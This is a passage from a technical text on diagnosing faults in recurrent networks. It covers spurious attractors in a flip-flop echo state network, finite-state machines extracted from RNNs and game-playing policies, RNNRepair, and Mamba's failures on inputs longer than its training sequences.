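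## A memory task: wrong outputs traced to extra stable states

An intent classifier can work well with three attractors for seven intents, so the number of attractors is a poor guide to whether it is working properly. In a memory task, an engineer knows in advance how many stable states the network should have and can easily spot an extra one. Ceni and colleagues explained a particular mistake by a trained network this way.

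### The task and the network

The two-bit flip-flop task requires a network to remember two bits, each +1 or −1, and output both at every step. The network has one input channel for each bit. On about 90% of steps, both inputs are 0 and the output should stay the same. On the other steps, one channel carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the output for that bit must take the pulse's value. For example, if the network holds (1, 1), a pulse of −1 on the first channel should change the output to (−1, 1). A pulse of +1 on the second channel should then change nothing. The four possible outputs and five possible inputs give 20 combinations, and the output should change in only eight of them.

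The network may go a long time without input between pulses, so the natural solution is to have one attractor for each output. That gives four attractors for two bits and $2^k$ for $k$ bits. Ceni and colleagues illustrated this with a hand-built network of two neurons, each with a self-weight of 3 and an input weight of 6 for its pulses. A neuron near +1 that receives a pulse of −1 moves to about $\tanh(3-6) = -0.995$ and stays there, while a pulse of +1 has almost no effect because the neuron is already saturated.

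The network with the mistake was much larger. It was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are random and stay that way, so that training fits only the readout. This one had 500 neurons, with 95 percent of the possible recurrent connections set to zero. It also fed its output back into the neurons. Leaving out a small noise term, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh\bigl((W_r + W_{fb}W_o)\,h_{t-1} + W_{in}x_t\bigr), \qquad y_t = W_o h_t$$

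where $W_r$ holds the random recurrent weights, $W_{fb}$ the random feedback weights, $W_{in}$ the input weights and $W_o$ the trained readout. Because $W_o$ appears in the update too, fitting the readout also changes how the state moves, and this is how training creates attractors.

During training, the network receives the correct answer through its feedback connections for 50,000 steps. A regression then finds the readout that best reproduces the targets from the recorded states. The network's own output replaces the correct answer only after this fit. The regression therefore doesn't account for other states where the finished network might settle, so training can create spurious attractors, which are attractors the task does not require.

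### From a trajectory to a graph of switches

The diagnostic method begins with the fixed-point search used on the text classifiers and keeps the stable points. It then determines which attractors the inputs can drive the state to from each starting point. Trying every direction in a 500-dimensional space is impractical, so Ceni and colleagues tried only the directions in which pulses push the state. For each attractor, they looked at pulses that arrived while the state was nearby, and subtracted the state before each pulse from the state just after it. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these differences to three dimensions.

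They then laid a grid of points over a cube in this three-dimensional space, centred on the attractor. From each grid point they ran the network without input until it settled, and recorded the attractor it reached. They drew the results as a graph, with an arrow from attractor A to attractor B if some of the points around A end at B. The stable states, and the switches between them that a large enough push can trigger, form what they call an excitable network attractor.

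Each arrow carries two measurements. The excitability threshold is the shortest distance from attractor $p_i$ to the basin of attractor $p_j$:

$$\delta_{ij} = \inf\{\lVert h - p_i \rVert : h \text{ lies in the basin of } p_j\}$$

For the one-neuron memory with $w = 0$, the threshold is 0.986, the distance from the stored state at −0.986 to the border at 0. At $w = 0.8$ the threshold is about 0.30, so a much smaller disturbance can flip the bit. In a large network, the nearest border may lie in a direction in which no input moves the state. The algorithm therefore estimates an input-driven threshold, the distance to the nearest grid point from which the state ends at $p_j$.

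The other measurement, effective excitability, also takes account of how much of the surrounding space leads to each attractor:

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\nu_{ij}}{\delta_{ij}}, \qquad \nu_{ij} = \frac{\text{grid points around } p_i \text{ that end at } p_j}{\text{grid points around } p_i \text{ that do not return to } p_i}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the input-driven threshold. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 grid points return to A, 300 end at B and 100 end at C. Suppose also that the nearest point ending at B is at distance 2 and the nearest ending at C is at distance 4. Then $\beta$ is 0.75/2 = 0.375 for the switch to B and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 for the switch to C, so B is six times as excitable as C.

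Effective excitability can rank switches, but it is not a probability. The grid weights every point in the cube equally, whereas real pulses land in a few small regions. The fraction $\nu_{ij}$ also ignores points that return to the start, so it can be large even when hardly any points leave.

Ceni and colleagues first tested the algorithm on networks they had built by hand, so they knew the correct answer. One network had four neurons that formed two independent one-bit memories. The algorithm found a threshold of about 0.83 for every switch that the task needs and about 1.19 for switches that flip both bits at once. The ratio of the two thresholds is close to $\sqrt{2}$, as expected when a double flip combines two equal pushes at right angles.

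### The mistake near step 13,200

A plot of the output from one of the 500-neuron networks showed a mistake around step 13,200, even though the network's mean squared error was only of the order of $10^{-3}$. The graph for this network contained six stable states, but the task requires four.

At one of the two spurious attractors, the output is (−0.84, −0.40). The correct output at the time of the mistake was (−1, −1), and the network has a proper attractor for it, with an output of (−1.03, −1.07). The arrow from this attractor to the spurious one has a relatively high effective excitability. Ceni and colleagues conclude that the network was in the right state until it switched to the spurious attractor and settled there. Since the correct answer did not change, the trigger was presumably a pulse that repeated a bit already in memory.

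The average error could not have revealed this. A mean squared error of $10^{-3}$ could come from a network that is off by about 0.03 on both outputs at every step, which is harmless for most purposes. It could also come from a network with a specific bug, whose outputs are perfect except on about one step in 190, when they are (−0.84, −0.40).

The signs of the outputs would not have revealed the error either, because both are still negative. The spurious states also act as stand-ins for the proper ones. Their most excitable arrows lead to correct attractors, so later pulses tend to bring the network back. In this test a pulse arrived every ten steps on average, which would have kept most visits to the spurious states short. With longer gaps between pulses, the wrong output would last longer.

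This is good evidence of where the fault is, since the wrong output matches a stable state that should not exist, and the graph contains a route to it. The evidence for the cause is weaker, because Ceni and colleagues did not remove the extra stable state and replay the same inputs to see whether the mistake disappeared.

The spurious attractor also cannot fully explain the mistake. By step 13,200, about 165 pulses repeating a stored bit would have arrived while the correct output was (−1, −1). If all of them had sent the network to the spurious attractor, its average error would have been roughly ten times the actual figure, so most of them must have been harmless. The pulse that caused the mistake may have arrived before the state had settled after an earlier pulse. Replaying the same inputs with a longer gap before that pulse would test this.

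Weak regularisation could explain why the extra states exist. The regression penalises large readout weights, and Ceni and colleagues report, without showing the results, that too small a penalty produces networks with many attractors. This is plausible because the readout weights are also part of the feedback loop, so larger weights let the network reinforce more patterns of activity. To test this, an engineer could keep the random weights, raise the penalty, refit the readout, and repeat both the search for stable states and the run that failed. Too large a penalty might remove attractors that the task needs, just as the one-neuron memory can no longer store a bit once its self-weight falls to 1.

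### Two equally accurate networks under noise

Ceni and colleagues also used the graphs to explain why some networks tolerate noise better than others. They took two networks with the same training error, about $10^{-4}$, and ran both on the same 100,000 steps of input while adding random noise to what each neuron received. One broke down when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.08, and the other at 0.14.

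The fragile network's graph had two arrows that the task does not require. Its other arrows were unbalanced, especially those leaving the attractors for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where some switches were much more excitable than others. The sturdier network had no extra arrows, and its arrows were balanced. The proposed explanation is that noise easily pushes a state into a nearby basin. Where one neighbouring basin fills most of the surrounding space, noise is also likely to send the state there when a pulse should trigger a different switch.

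This explanation makes sense, but it rests on only two networks. They differed in both their unwanted arrows and their balance, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The noise was also raised in steps, so we know only that the fragile network failed between 0.05 and 0.08 and the other between 0.12 and 0.14. A stronger test would rank several dozen equally accurate networks by their graphs before adding noise, then compare the ranking with the noise levels at which they fail.

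A missing arrow is also weak evidence, because a small basin could fit between the grid points. The grid had 12 points along each edge of a cube 18 units wide, so neighbouring points were about 1.6 units apart. Ceni and colleagues acknowledge that the sturdier network may have unwanted basins too small for the grid to detect.

### The cost of the grid

The number of network runs grows quickly with a finer grid, and even faster with extra dimensions. With 12 points per edge, each attractor requires 1,728 runs in three dimensions, almost 3 million in six, and about 62 billion in ten. The number of attractors also doubles with every bit the network has to store. The method was practical here because pulses moved the state in only three important directions, but a task with richer inputs may use many more.

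An engineer who only needs one point on the border between two basins can find it with much less computation by searching along the line between their attractors. The engineer runs the network from the line's midpoint, sees which attractor it reaches, and repeats this on the half that must contain the border. Twenty runs locate the crossing to within a millionth of the line's length. But the distance to this crossing can overestimate the excitability threshold, because the border may be closer in another direction.

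Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to represent the whole border. Its output is a single number, $\psi(h)$, which has to grow exponentially as the state moves:

$$\psi(h(t)) = \psi(h(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

A state exactly on the border never reaches either attractor. In the simplest case it approaches a saddle, where the motion stops and $\psi$ can no longer grow, so $\psi$ must be zero all along the border. An optimiser can then search for the nearest state where $\psi = 0$, and the distance to it estimates the excitability threshold.

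They tested this on a 64-neuron network that stored one bit. The learned border closely matched direct simulations along curves connecting the two attractors, and the push calculated from it was shorter than one aimed straight at the other attractor. However, training can produce a function that is zero throughout a basin, which they discourage with an extra penalty. They also give no guarantee of how accurately the function locates the border.

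An engineer can calculate the border more directly for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The update of such a network is linear within each of many regions. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) start from a saddle and trace the border from region to region. They note that earlier methods for such systems worked only up to about five dimensions. Their algorithm assumes that each state has exactly one predecessor, which is not true of every trained network.

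### Spurious and drifting states in other networks

Spurious attractors also appear in networks trained for tasks other than storing bits. O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025), in *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, trained networks with 100 neurons to reproduce the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. As in an echo state network, the recurrent weights were random and training fitted only the readout. They used 50 random weight matrices and started each trained network from 100 random states to see where it ended up.

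The frequency of spurious attractors depended on the scale of the recurrent weights, measured by the size of the largest eigenvalue. At a scale of 0, every network had only spurious attractors. Between about 0.3 and 0.7, the most common outcome was a good reproduction with no spurious attractors. O'Hagan and colleagues rescaled the same 50 matrices each time, so these differences came from the scale and not from a new random draw. The flip-flop diagnosis lacks this kind of intervention, although the two tasks are very different.

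O'Hagan and colleagues attribute the spurious attractors to the tanh function, which keeps the state within bounds. If the intended attractor is missing or unstable, the state cannot grow without limit, so it has to end up somewhere else. In a related task, they added training examples to cover the gaps between the learned patterns. Spurious attractors still appeared, but other training settings also had to change, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added examples. An engineer who removes one spurious attractor should therefore repeat the search, in case the state now settles in another.

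As in the one-neuron memory, the input alone can change the number of stable states. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) counts the stable responses a network can have to the same input sequence. Its simplest example is a neuron with a self-weight of 1.01 and a randomly varying input. When the input stays within ±0.0006, the neuron has two stable responses, and its starting state determines which one it follows. When the input varies within ±0.01, only one response remains, and it moves between the places where the two used to be.

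A graph computed at zero input is a reasonable approximation for the flip-flop network, whose input is usually zero. For other tasks, an easy check is to start the network from many random states, feed every copy the same input sequence and count the groups they converge into. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues did this with 100 starting states for a 500-neuron network that had to follow one of two signals depending on context, and found the two responses that the task required. Extra responses may be a sign of incorrect training. The check needs no grid, but it can miss an attractor with a small basin.

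Extra stable states are not always a fault. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, trained networks to remember an angle. An angle can take any value on a circle, so a perfect memory would need a continuous ring of fixed points, which is as fragile as an exact line attractor. Most of the trained networks instead had a ring on which stable points alternated with saddles, and the stored angle drifted slowly along it towards a stable point. This happened in simple ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

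Over short periods, the fastest drift on the ring limits the error, because the average error after $t$ steps cannot exceed $t$ times that speed. At 0.001 radians per step, the average error after the 256 steps used in training would be at most 0.256 radians, or about 15 degrees. Over much longer periods, the number of stable points matters more. If $n$ stable points are evenly spaced and the saddles lie halfway between them, an angle ends up on average $90/n$ degrees from where it started. Six stable points, two more than a two-bit memory needs, would give an average error of 15 degrees, too large for a precise memory of an angle. The error falls to about 11 degrees with eight points and less than 4 degrees with 24. Ságodi and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained networks. The average long-term error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, even among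 networks that had performed equally well over 256 steps.

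## Formal languages and control policies: grouping hidden states to expose mistakes

Remembering an angle requires a continuous range of states, but many tasks need only a few states. For these tasks, an engineer can run the network on many inputs, sort the hidden states into groups, and record which group follows which after each input symbol, ignoring the exact position of each hidden state. The result is a finite-state machine, a list of states that each have one arrow to a next state for every possible input symbol. Attractors are the continuous counterpart of these states. A program can compare the extracted machine, arrow by arrow, with the one the task requires.

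### Odd or even

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The correct machine has two states. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. Now suppose that a trained network's hidden states fall into three groups:

| Group | Answer | Next group after 0 | Next group after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | even | A | B |
| B | odd | C | A |
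| C | odd | A | A |

This network is right on every string of one to three symbols except 100, where its state no longer records the 1 after two 0s. A program can find this string by running the extracted machine and the correct one on the same strings, shortest first, until their answers differ. The table also shows that the fault is in the arrow leaving C after a 0, which should lead back to C. If it did, B and C would behave identically, and merging them would give the correct two-state machine.

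Careless grouping can hide the fault. Suppose the analyst merges B and C because both output "odd". A 0 then leads from the merged group sometimes back to itself and sometimes to A, and on random strings the first happens twice as often. If the analyst keeps only the more common arrow, the result is the correct machine, which doesn't show the bug. When the same input leads from one group to two different groups, the original group probably contains states that behave differently.

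van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 neurons on this task, using all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted a machine after each pass through the data. They gave every string its own state and treated two states as one when their hidden vectors coincided. The machine first grew into a complete tree, which for these strings means 2,047 states. Then states merged until the machine was finite, and the network became accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Some redundant states remained, but a standard minimisation algorithm reduced the machine to the correct two.

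With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the merging never happened. Those networks also fitted their training data, but they did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The two kinds of network differed in their number of states but could not be distinguished by training loss.

### Queries and counterexamples

In the three-group example, the analyst had to choose the groups in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a method that uses the network's outputs to determine when to split a group. The method builds on L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the network and, if not, returns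 a string on which they differ.

Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query concerns infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to look for a difference:

1. Put all hidden states in one group.
2. Let L* propose the smallest machine that fits the answers so far.
3. Follow the machine and the network together, shortest strings first, and note which machine state goes with each group of hidden states.
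4. If the machine and the network disagree on a string, give that string to L* as a counterexample and return to step 2.
5. If one group goes with two different machine states, find an ending that makes those two states give different answers. Add it to the strings that led to the group, and run them through the network. If the machine is wrong about one of them, that string is a counterexample. If the machine is right, the group is too coarse, so split it and return to step 3.
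6. Stop when no conflict remains or time runs out.

Each split adds one group, and a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, draws the boundary. The first split is more aggressive and cuts the space along ten dimensions at once, because a very coarse grouping can make the procedure stop too early.

The odd-or-even network shows how this can happen. Suppose L* proposes the correct two-state machine. If B and C are in separate groups, the search follows the string 100 into group A, which it has already matched to the machine's "even" state, but the machine is in its "odd" state after 100. Running 100 through the network confirms the disagreement. If B and C share a group, the search explores that group only from the state after the string 1, so it finds no conflict and accepts a machine that lacks the network's bug.

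Every counterexample is real, because the network itself classified the string. But a search that finds none does not prove that the machine and network match, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the method on 54 networks trained to imitate randomly generated machines, and it recovered the exact machine in 36 cases. In one case it stopped at two states when the task needed five.

### Short strings that the test sets missed

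Weiss and colleagues then applied the method to three networks that seemed perfect. Each had 100 percent accuracy on its training set of 20,000 or 40,000 strings and on a test set of 2,000. The first recognised simple email addresses. The second recognised strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. The third recognised unnested lists in a simplified version of the JSON data format. The table shows what the search found within 400 seconds per network.

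| Task | Network | Counterexamples generated | Network errors among them | Example wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | LSTM | 7 | 3 | `25.net` |
| Digits in order | LSTM | 14 | 5 | `aca11` |
| JSON lists | GRU | 13 | 8 | `[0,F` |

The two numerical columns differ because a counterexample is a string on which the network and the extracted machine disagree, and sometimes the machine is wrong. Someone still has to check each string against the task's definition to see which is right.

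For the digits network, L* proposed exactly the right machine for the task after 9.5 seconds. Stopping there would have missed a mistake in the network. The procedure kept looking and, 85 seconds later, found that the network wrongly accepted `aca11`, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The last machine it proposed had 118 states. Because the method adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, this size reflects the complexity of the network's actual rule.

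A perfect score on 2,000 test strings implies, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 0.15 percent on similar strings. It is weak evidence about strings that the test generator rarely produces. For the email task, the training and test sets came from the same generator, which made invalid examples by altering valid addresses in a few places. Very short invalid strings such as `25.net` were probably rare in both sets.

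Guiding the search with hidden states made it much more efficient. On the email network, random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. On a GRU trained to recognise balanced parentheses, random sampling found one new counterexample, while the guided search found nine, including an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the parentheses network's mistake to overfitting to quirks of the training data, but they did not test this by retraining. An obvious repair would be to add the misclassified strings to the training set, retrain, and run the search again. The second search matters because a network could learn to reject `25.net` and still accept `26.net`.

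### Hidden Markov models

A finite-state machine always moves to the same next state after the same input. In a hidden Markov model, the next state is a matter of chance. The model has a fixed number of states, a probability $T_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and for each state a probability of producing each possible observation. If $p_t(i)$ is the current probability of being in state $i$, the model predicts the next character $y_{t+1}$ of a text with probability

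$$P(y_{t+1}) = \sum_i \sum_j p_t(i)\,T_{ij}\,P(y_{t+1}\mid j)$$

In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) first fitted a 20-state hidden Markov model to the hidden states of an LSTM that predicted text one character at a time. It was a poor substitute for the LSTM, and grouping the hidden states into 20 evidently discarded much of what the LSTM had stored. On Shakespeare's plays, the model's average log likelihood was −2.74 per character, which corresponds to giving the correct character a typical probability of about 6.5 percent. A 20-state model fitted directly to the text scored −2.50, or about 8.2 percent, and an LSTM with 20 neurons scored −2.03, or about 13 percent.

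Krakovna and Doshi-Velez then reversed the order, training the hidden Markov model on the text first and feeding its state probabilities into the output layer of a small LSTM, which only had to learn what the simpler model missed. Adding a ten-state Markov model to a five-neuron LSTM improved the Shakespeare score from −2.41 to −2.30. With 20 neurons, adding the same Markov model slightly worsened the score, from −2.03 to −2.05. In a later version of the paper, they also tried to predict heartbeats from hospital monitoring data, but on records from several patients the hybrid did not make it possible to use a smaller LSTM.

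Colouring the text by state showed that the two parts of the hybrid tracked partly different features. In Linux kernel source code, for example, they picked out spaces, indentation and comments differently. This could help an engineer see which part stops tracking a comment, but the paper does not trace a particular error. The hybrid is also a new model, so its states cannot explain a bug in an already trained LSTM.

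### Small machines from game-playing policies

A policy is a network that selects actions based on its observations. Grouping is harder here because the observations are images rather than symbols. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained two autoencoders, networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it, one on the policy's hidden states and the other on its image features. Every number in the compressed codes had to be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted both autoencoders into the policy, so that its memory and visual input passed through discrete codes. Where this lowered the score, they retrained the modified network to imitate the original. They then recorded which codes followed which and merged equivalent states.

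For the Atari game Pong, this reduced 373 states to three, one for each action, and the policy still had a perfect score of 21. Each of the ten remaining types of observation led to the same action whatever the previous state, so the machine needed no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine had only one type of observation, so it ignored the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step.

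Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging equivalent states had made the machines harder to understand. In Pong, screens that looked quite different to a person ended up in the same state. They therefore kept the original machine and collapsed only the stretches in which each state has one successor, leaving the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

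One Pong policy had a single decision point, reached once per round, where it chose among three loops of actions. The screens that led to different choices were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy was responding to that difference. To test whether the choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept each removal that did not lower the score beyond a set tolerance. They were able to remove all the Pong branches without lowering the score.

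The same was true of all seven Atari games they studied. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points, and it still scored 1,820 after all of them were removed. The experiment shows that the policies did not need to use the screen in these games, because the games were deterministic and a fixed sequence of actions worked. The original networks did branch on the screen, so the experiment does not show that they ignored it. The earlier finding that Pong needs no memory is consistent with the later one that it needs no observations. In a deterministic game, either the screen or the time elapsed is enough to choose an action, because each can be worked out from the other.

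A high score is not proof that the policy is tracking the ball, though an engineer who saw it hit every ball would naturally assume so. Starting the game after a random delay would quickly test whether the original network can adapt.

CartPole and Lunar Lander are control tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, one machine kept two decision points. One of these switched from pushing left to pushing right according to the pole's velocity, which is a sensible strategy. In Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, one machine still had 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, too many for a short explanation. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly visited different states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse.

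### RNNRepair: from groups of states to training examples

Extracted machines help find mistakes, but most of this work does not go on to repair them. In *RNNRepair*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021) use groups of hidden states to decide what new training data would correct a given mistake.

The method first records the hidden states for all the training data and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which sorts them into overlapping groups. The number of groups starts at one and increases until the states within each group mostly lead to the same prediction. Then, for every pair of a group and an input, the method stores the training examples in which that input arrived while the network's hidden state was in that group. This index links a step in a failed run to the training examples that had the same input in the same group.

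The repair for whole examples works as follows:

1. Find the training examples whose sequences of groups and predictions most resemble those of the misclassified input.
2. Take those that have the correct label and create variations of them, for instance by rotating an image.
3. Keep the variations that resemble the failed run more closely than any of the similar examples with the wrong label.
4. Add these to the training data and retrain.

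Xie and colleagues tested this on an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits row by row. They selected 23 test images that seven training runs had all misclassified and generated 161 new training images. They trained 50 networks on each version of the data. Retraining on the original data corrected an average of 5.7 percent of the 23 errors. Adding 161 randomly chosen variations corrected 18.7 percent, and adding the selected ones corrected 50.9 percent. The random control shows that the choice of examples helped, not just the extra data. But the 23 images guided that choice, so the result measures targeted repair and not accuracy on new images.

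A second procedure deals with single words. One misclassified text was "Just noticed who gave that lulz". For each of the first five words, the index held between 5 and 89 training examples in which the word followed the same group of states as in this text. For "lulz" it held none, and at that word the prediction changed from positive to negative. The repair inserts such a word into training sentences that have the correct label, at a point where the network is in the same group, and then retrains the network. The table compares the percentage of errors this corrects with the percentage corrected by inserting the word into random sentences, for a dataset of toxic comments and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

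| Sentences changed per error | Toxic, random | Toxic, RNNRepair | SST, random | SST, RNNRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 26.1 | 30.4 |
| 15 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 21.7 | 52.2 |
| 25 | 65.9 | 72.7 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| 35 | 66.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 65.2 |
| 45 | 61.4 | 81.8 | 60.9 | 65.2 |

The advantage is clear on toxic comments once there are enough sentences, but less certain on SST. The paper gives 23 errors for Toxic and 115 for SST, but the two counts may be swapped, because every SST percentage is a multiple of 1/23. If so, the final SST difference of about four points comes from a single sentence.

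The method also assumes that inserting the word doesn't change the sentence's label. This is reasonable for "heck", which caused one harmless comment to be flagged. If the word were an insult, the network would learn to let abuse through, so someone should check the words before retraining.

### Following one misclassified review

It is also possible to find the word that changed a prediction without grouping hidden states. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, draw the hidden state's path through a review on a two-dimensional map and colour each point by the label the network would give if the review ended there.

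One negative film review started on the negative side of the map but crossed to the positive side in its second half, which names an actor, praises a different film and ends with the words "academy award winner". In another review, the prediction moved strongly towards positive at an actress's name alone. The names may have caused these shifts, and replacing them with neutral words would test this.

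The map uses t-SNE, a projection that is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances. Garcia and colleagues show one path in which the longer of two lines on the map represents the smaller change in the hidden state, so their tool also plots the actual distances.

### When the extracted machine is faithful

A match can be expected in simple cases. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language, meaning one that a finite-state machine can recognise, must organise its states to correspond to that machine. Robust learning is a strict condition, and the email network did not meet it despite its perfect test score. Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, because they can be nested to any depth. When Weiss and colleagues extracted machines for that task,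 each early counterexample only led L* to a machine that handled one more level of nesting.

Extraction can introduce errors. Koul and colleagues trained a network to accept strings in which the number of 0s and the number of 1s are both even, and it was 100 percent accurate. With 16 units in the compressed code, they recovered the correct four-state machine. With eight units, they got 115 states and 96 percent accuracy. Someone who saw only the second machine might have blamed the network. The original Breakout policy scored 773, but the best discrete version scored 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the discrete version did not press it. This moment is so rare that the autoencoders had reconstructed it poorly. Anyone who finds a fault in an extracted machine should therefore reproduce it in the original network before trying to repair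 the network.

The simplest groupings are impractical for large hidden states. Dividing each of 50 components into two intervals gives $2^{50}$ cells, about a million billion. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on their networks, the extraction did not finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. Clustering limits the number of states but can be too coarse. With up to 100 clusters, it produced a machine for the email task that rejected every string.

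Natural language adds the problem of a large vocabulary. A machine with 100 groups and 10,000 words has a million transitions, most of which would never occur in a test set. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with a type of machine that can take very large or even infinite sets of inputs. The method still relies on hidden states with similar meanings lying close together, and the paper compares it with earlier methods on simple languages of 0s and 1s.

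Some tasks also lack natural groups. The sentiment networks stored a running total along a line. If that line were cut into ten segments, a mildly positive word would sometimes change the group and sometimes have no visible effect. Van Rossem and Saxe accept that a machine may describe a network incompletely when the data are continuous. Fixed points and time constants are the better tools for such networks.

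Recent work has partly moved away from explaining existing networks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's architecture and training so that its states are easier to cluster. This suits building an accurate machine, but not debugging a network already in use. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds machines from the logs of language-model agents rather than from hidden states. For an airline's customer-service agent, it finds 6 states when it groups steps by who is acting and 18 when it also separates the agent's tools. To keep the machine small, it deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless that is the only way out of a state. An engineer looking for rare mistakes would want to keep those transitions.

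## Mamba on long inputs: errors traced to unfamiliar states

Grouping hidden states works best when a task needs only a few states. A Mamba language model carries up to millions of numbers from one token to the next and predicts ordinary text, so nobody can write down the finite-state machine it should match. Researchers debugging its failures on long inputs instead tracked simple statistics of the state, such as its magnitude, and changed the initial state used in training.

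The fault also differs from the one in the flip-flop network. A Mamba layer cannot have spurious attractors because its update is linear, but it may still be moving towards its single resting state long after the length of the longest training sequence.

### How old content persists

Each Mamba layer updates and reads its state as follows:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

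Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$. $A_t$ sets how much old content remains, $B_t$ sets where and how strongly the new input goes in, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. All three depend on the current token. Most of the experiments below use Mamba-2, the 2024 version, in which each layer's state has several parts called heads and $A_t$ is a single number per head. The selection gate $\Delta_t$ controls both keeping and writing:

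$$\Delta_t = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,w^{\top}u_t + b}\bigr), \qquad A_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}, \qquad B_t = \Delta_t \tilde B_t$$

The vector $u_t$ represents the current token as it enters the layer, and $\tilde B_t$ is computed from it. The learned parameters are $w$, $b$ and the positive number $a$. When $\Delta_t$ is near 0, $A_t$ is near 1, so the head keeps its old content and writes almost none of the new input. A large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the old content and writes the new input strongly.

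Two steps of the update give $h_1 = A_1A_0h_{-1} + A_1B_0x_0 + B_1x_1$, where $h_{-1}$ is the state before the first token. Continuing in the same way gives

$$h_t = (A_t \cdots A_0)\,h_{-1} + \sum_{s=0}^{t} (A_t \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s x_s$$

The first term is what remains of the initial state, and the sum is what remains of the inputs. If a head keeps 99.9 percent of its content at every step, 13 percent of the initial state remains after 2,048 tokens and 0.03 percent after 8,192. If it keeps 99.99 percent, the figures are 81 and 44 percent.

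Standard implementations set $h_{-1}$ to zero, so in training the state always builds up from zero. Suppose that each token adds 1 to a head's state. The head that keeps 99.9 percent of its state at each token reaches 871 after 2,048 tokens and levels off at 1,000. The head that keeps 99.99 percent reaches only 1,852 after 2,048 tokens, then 5,592 after 8,192 tokens, and eventually levels off at 10,000. Both heads are stable because $A_t$ is always below 1. But if training sequences have 2,048 tokens, the rest of the model is never trained on states above 1,852 from the second head.

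### Prediction beyond the training length

Mamba's predictions get worse on inputs longer than its training sequences, which shows up as higher perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on books and found a perplexity of 9.5 at 2,000 tokens, 25 at 8,000 and 1,479 at 64,000.

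To locate where predictions fail, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, calculated perplexity separately for each position in a text:

$$\text{perplexity}(t) = \exp\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(x_t \mid x_{0:t-1})\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $q$ is the probability the model gave it, and the average is over many texts. By their definition, a model generalises in length if its perplexity, after reaching its lowest value within the training length, never rises above that value. This standard is reasonable because extra context should make the next token easier to predict, or at least no harder. The official Mamba-2 models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, did not meet it.

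In models trained from scratch, longer training sequences made the failure less likely, and larger models needed longer ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also trained an 85m model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested it at several stages. It generalised well until it had seen more than about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the standard recommendation for its size. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it cannot be the whole cause of the failure. In a 45m model, a longer learning-rate warm-up also made the failure worse.

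### Effective Remembrance

A model that used only the last 2,048 tokens would have no trouble with long inputs, because every prediction would resemble one from training. Mamba has no simple way to drop earlier tokens from its state, so they must be interfering with its use of recent ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured their influence by deleting the first $t$ tokens of a text and comparing the model's predictions at a later position $T$:

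$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\,\bigl|\,q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T})\,\bigr|$$

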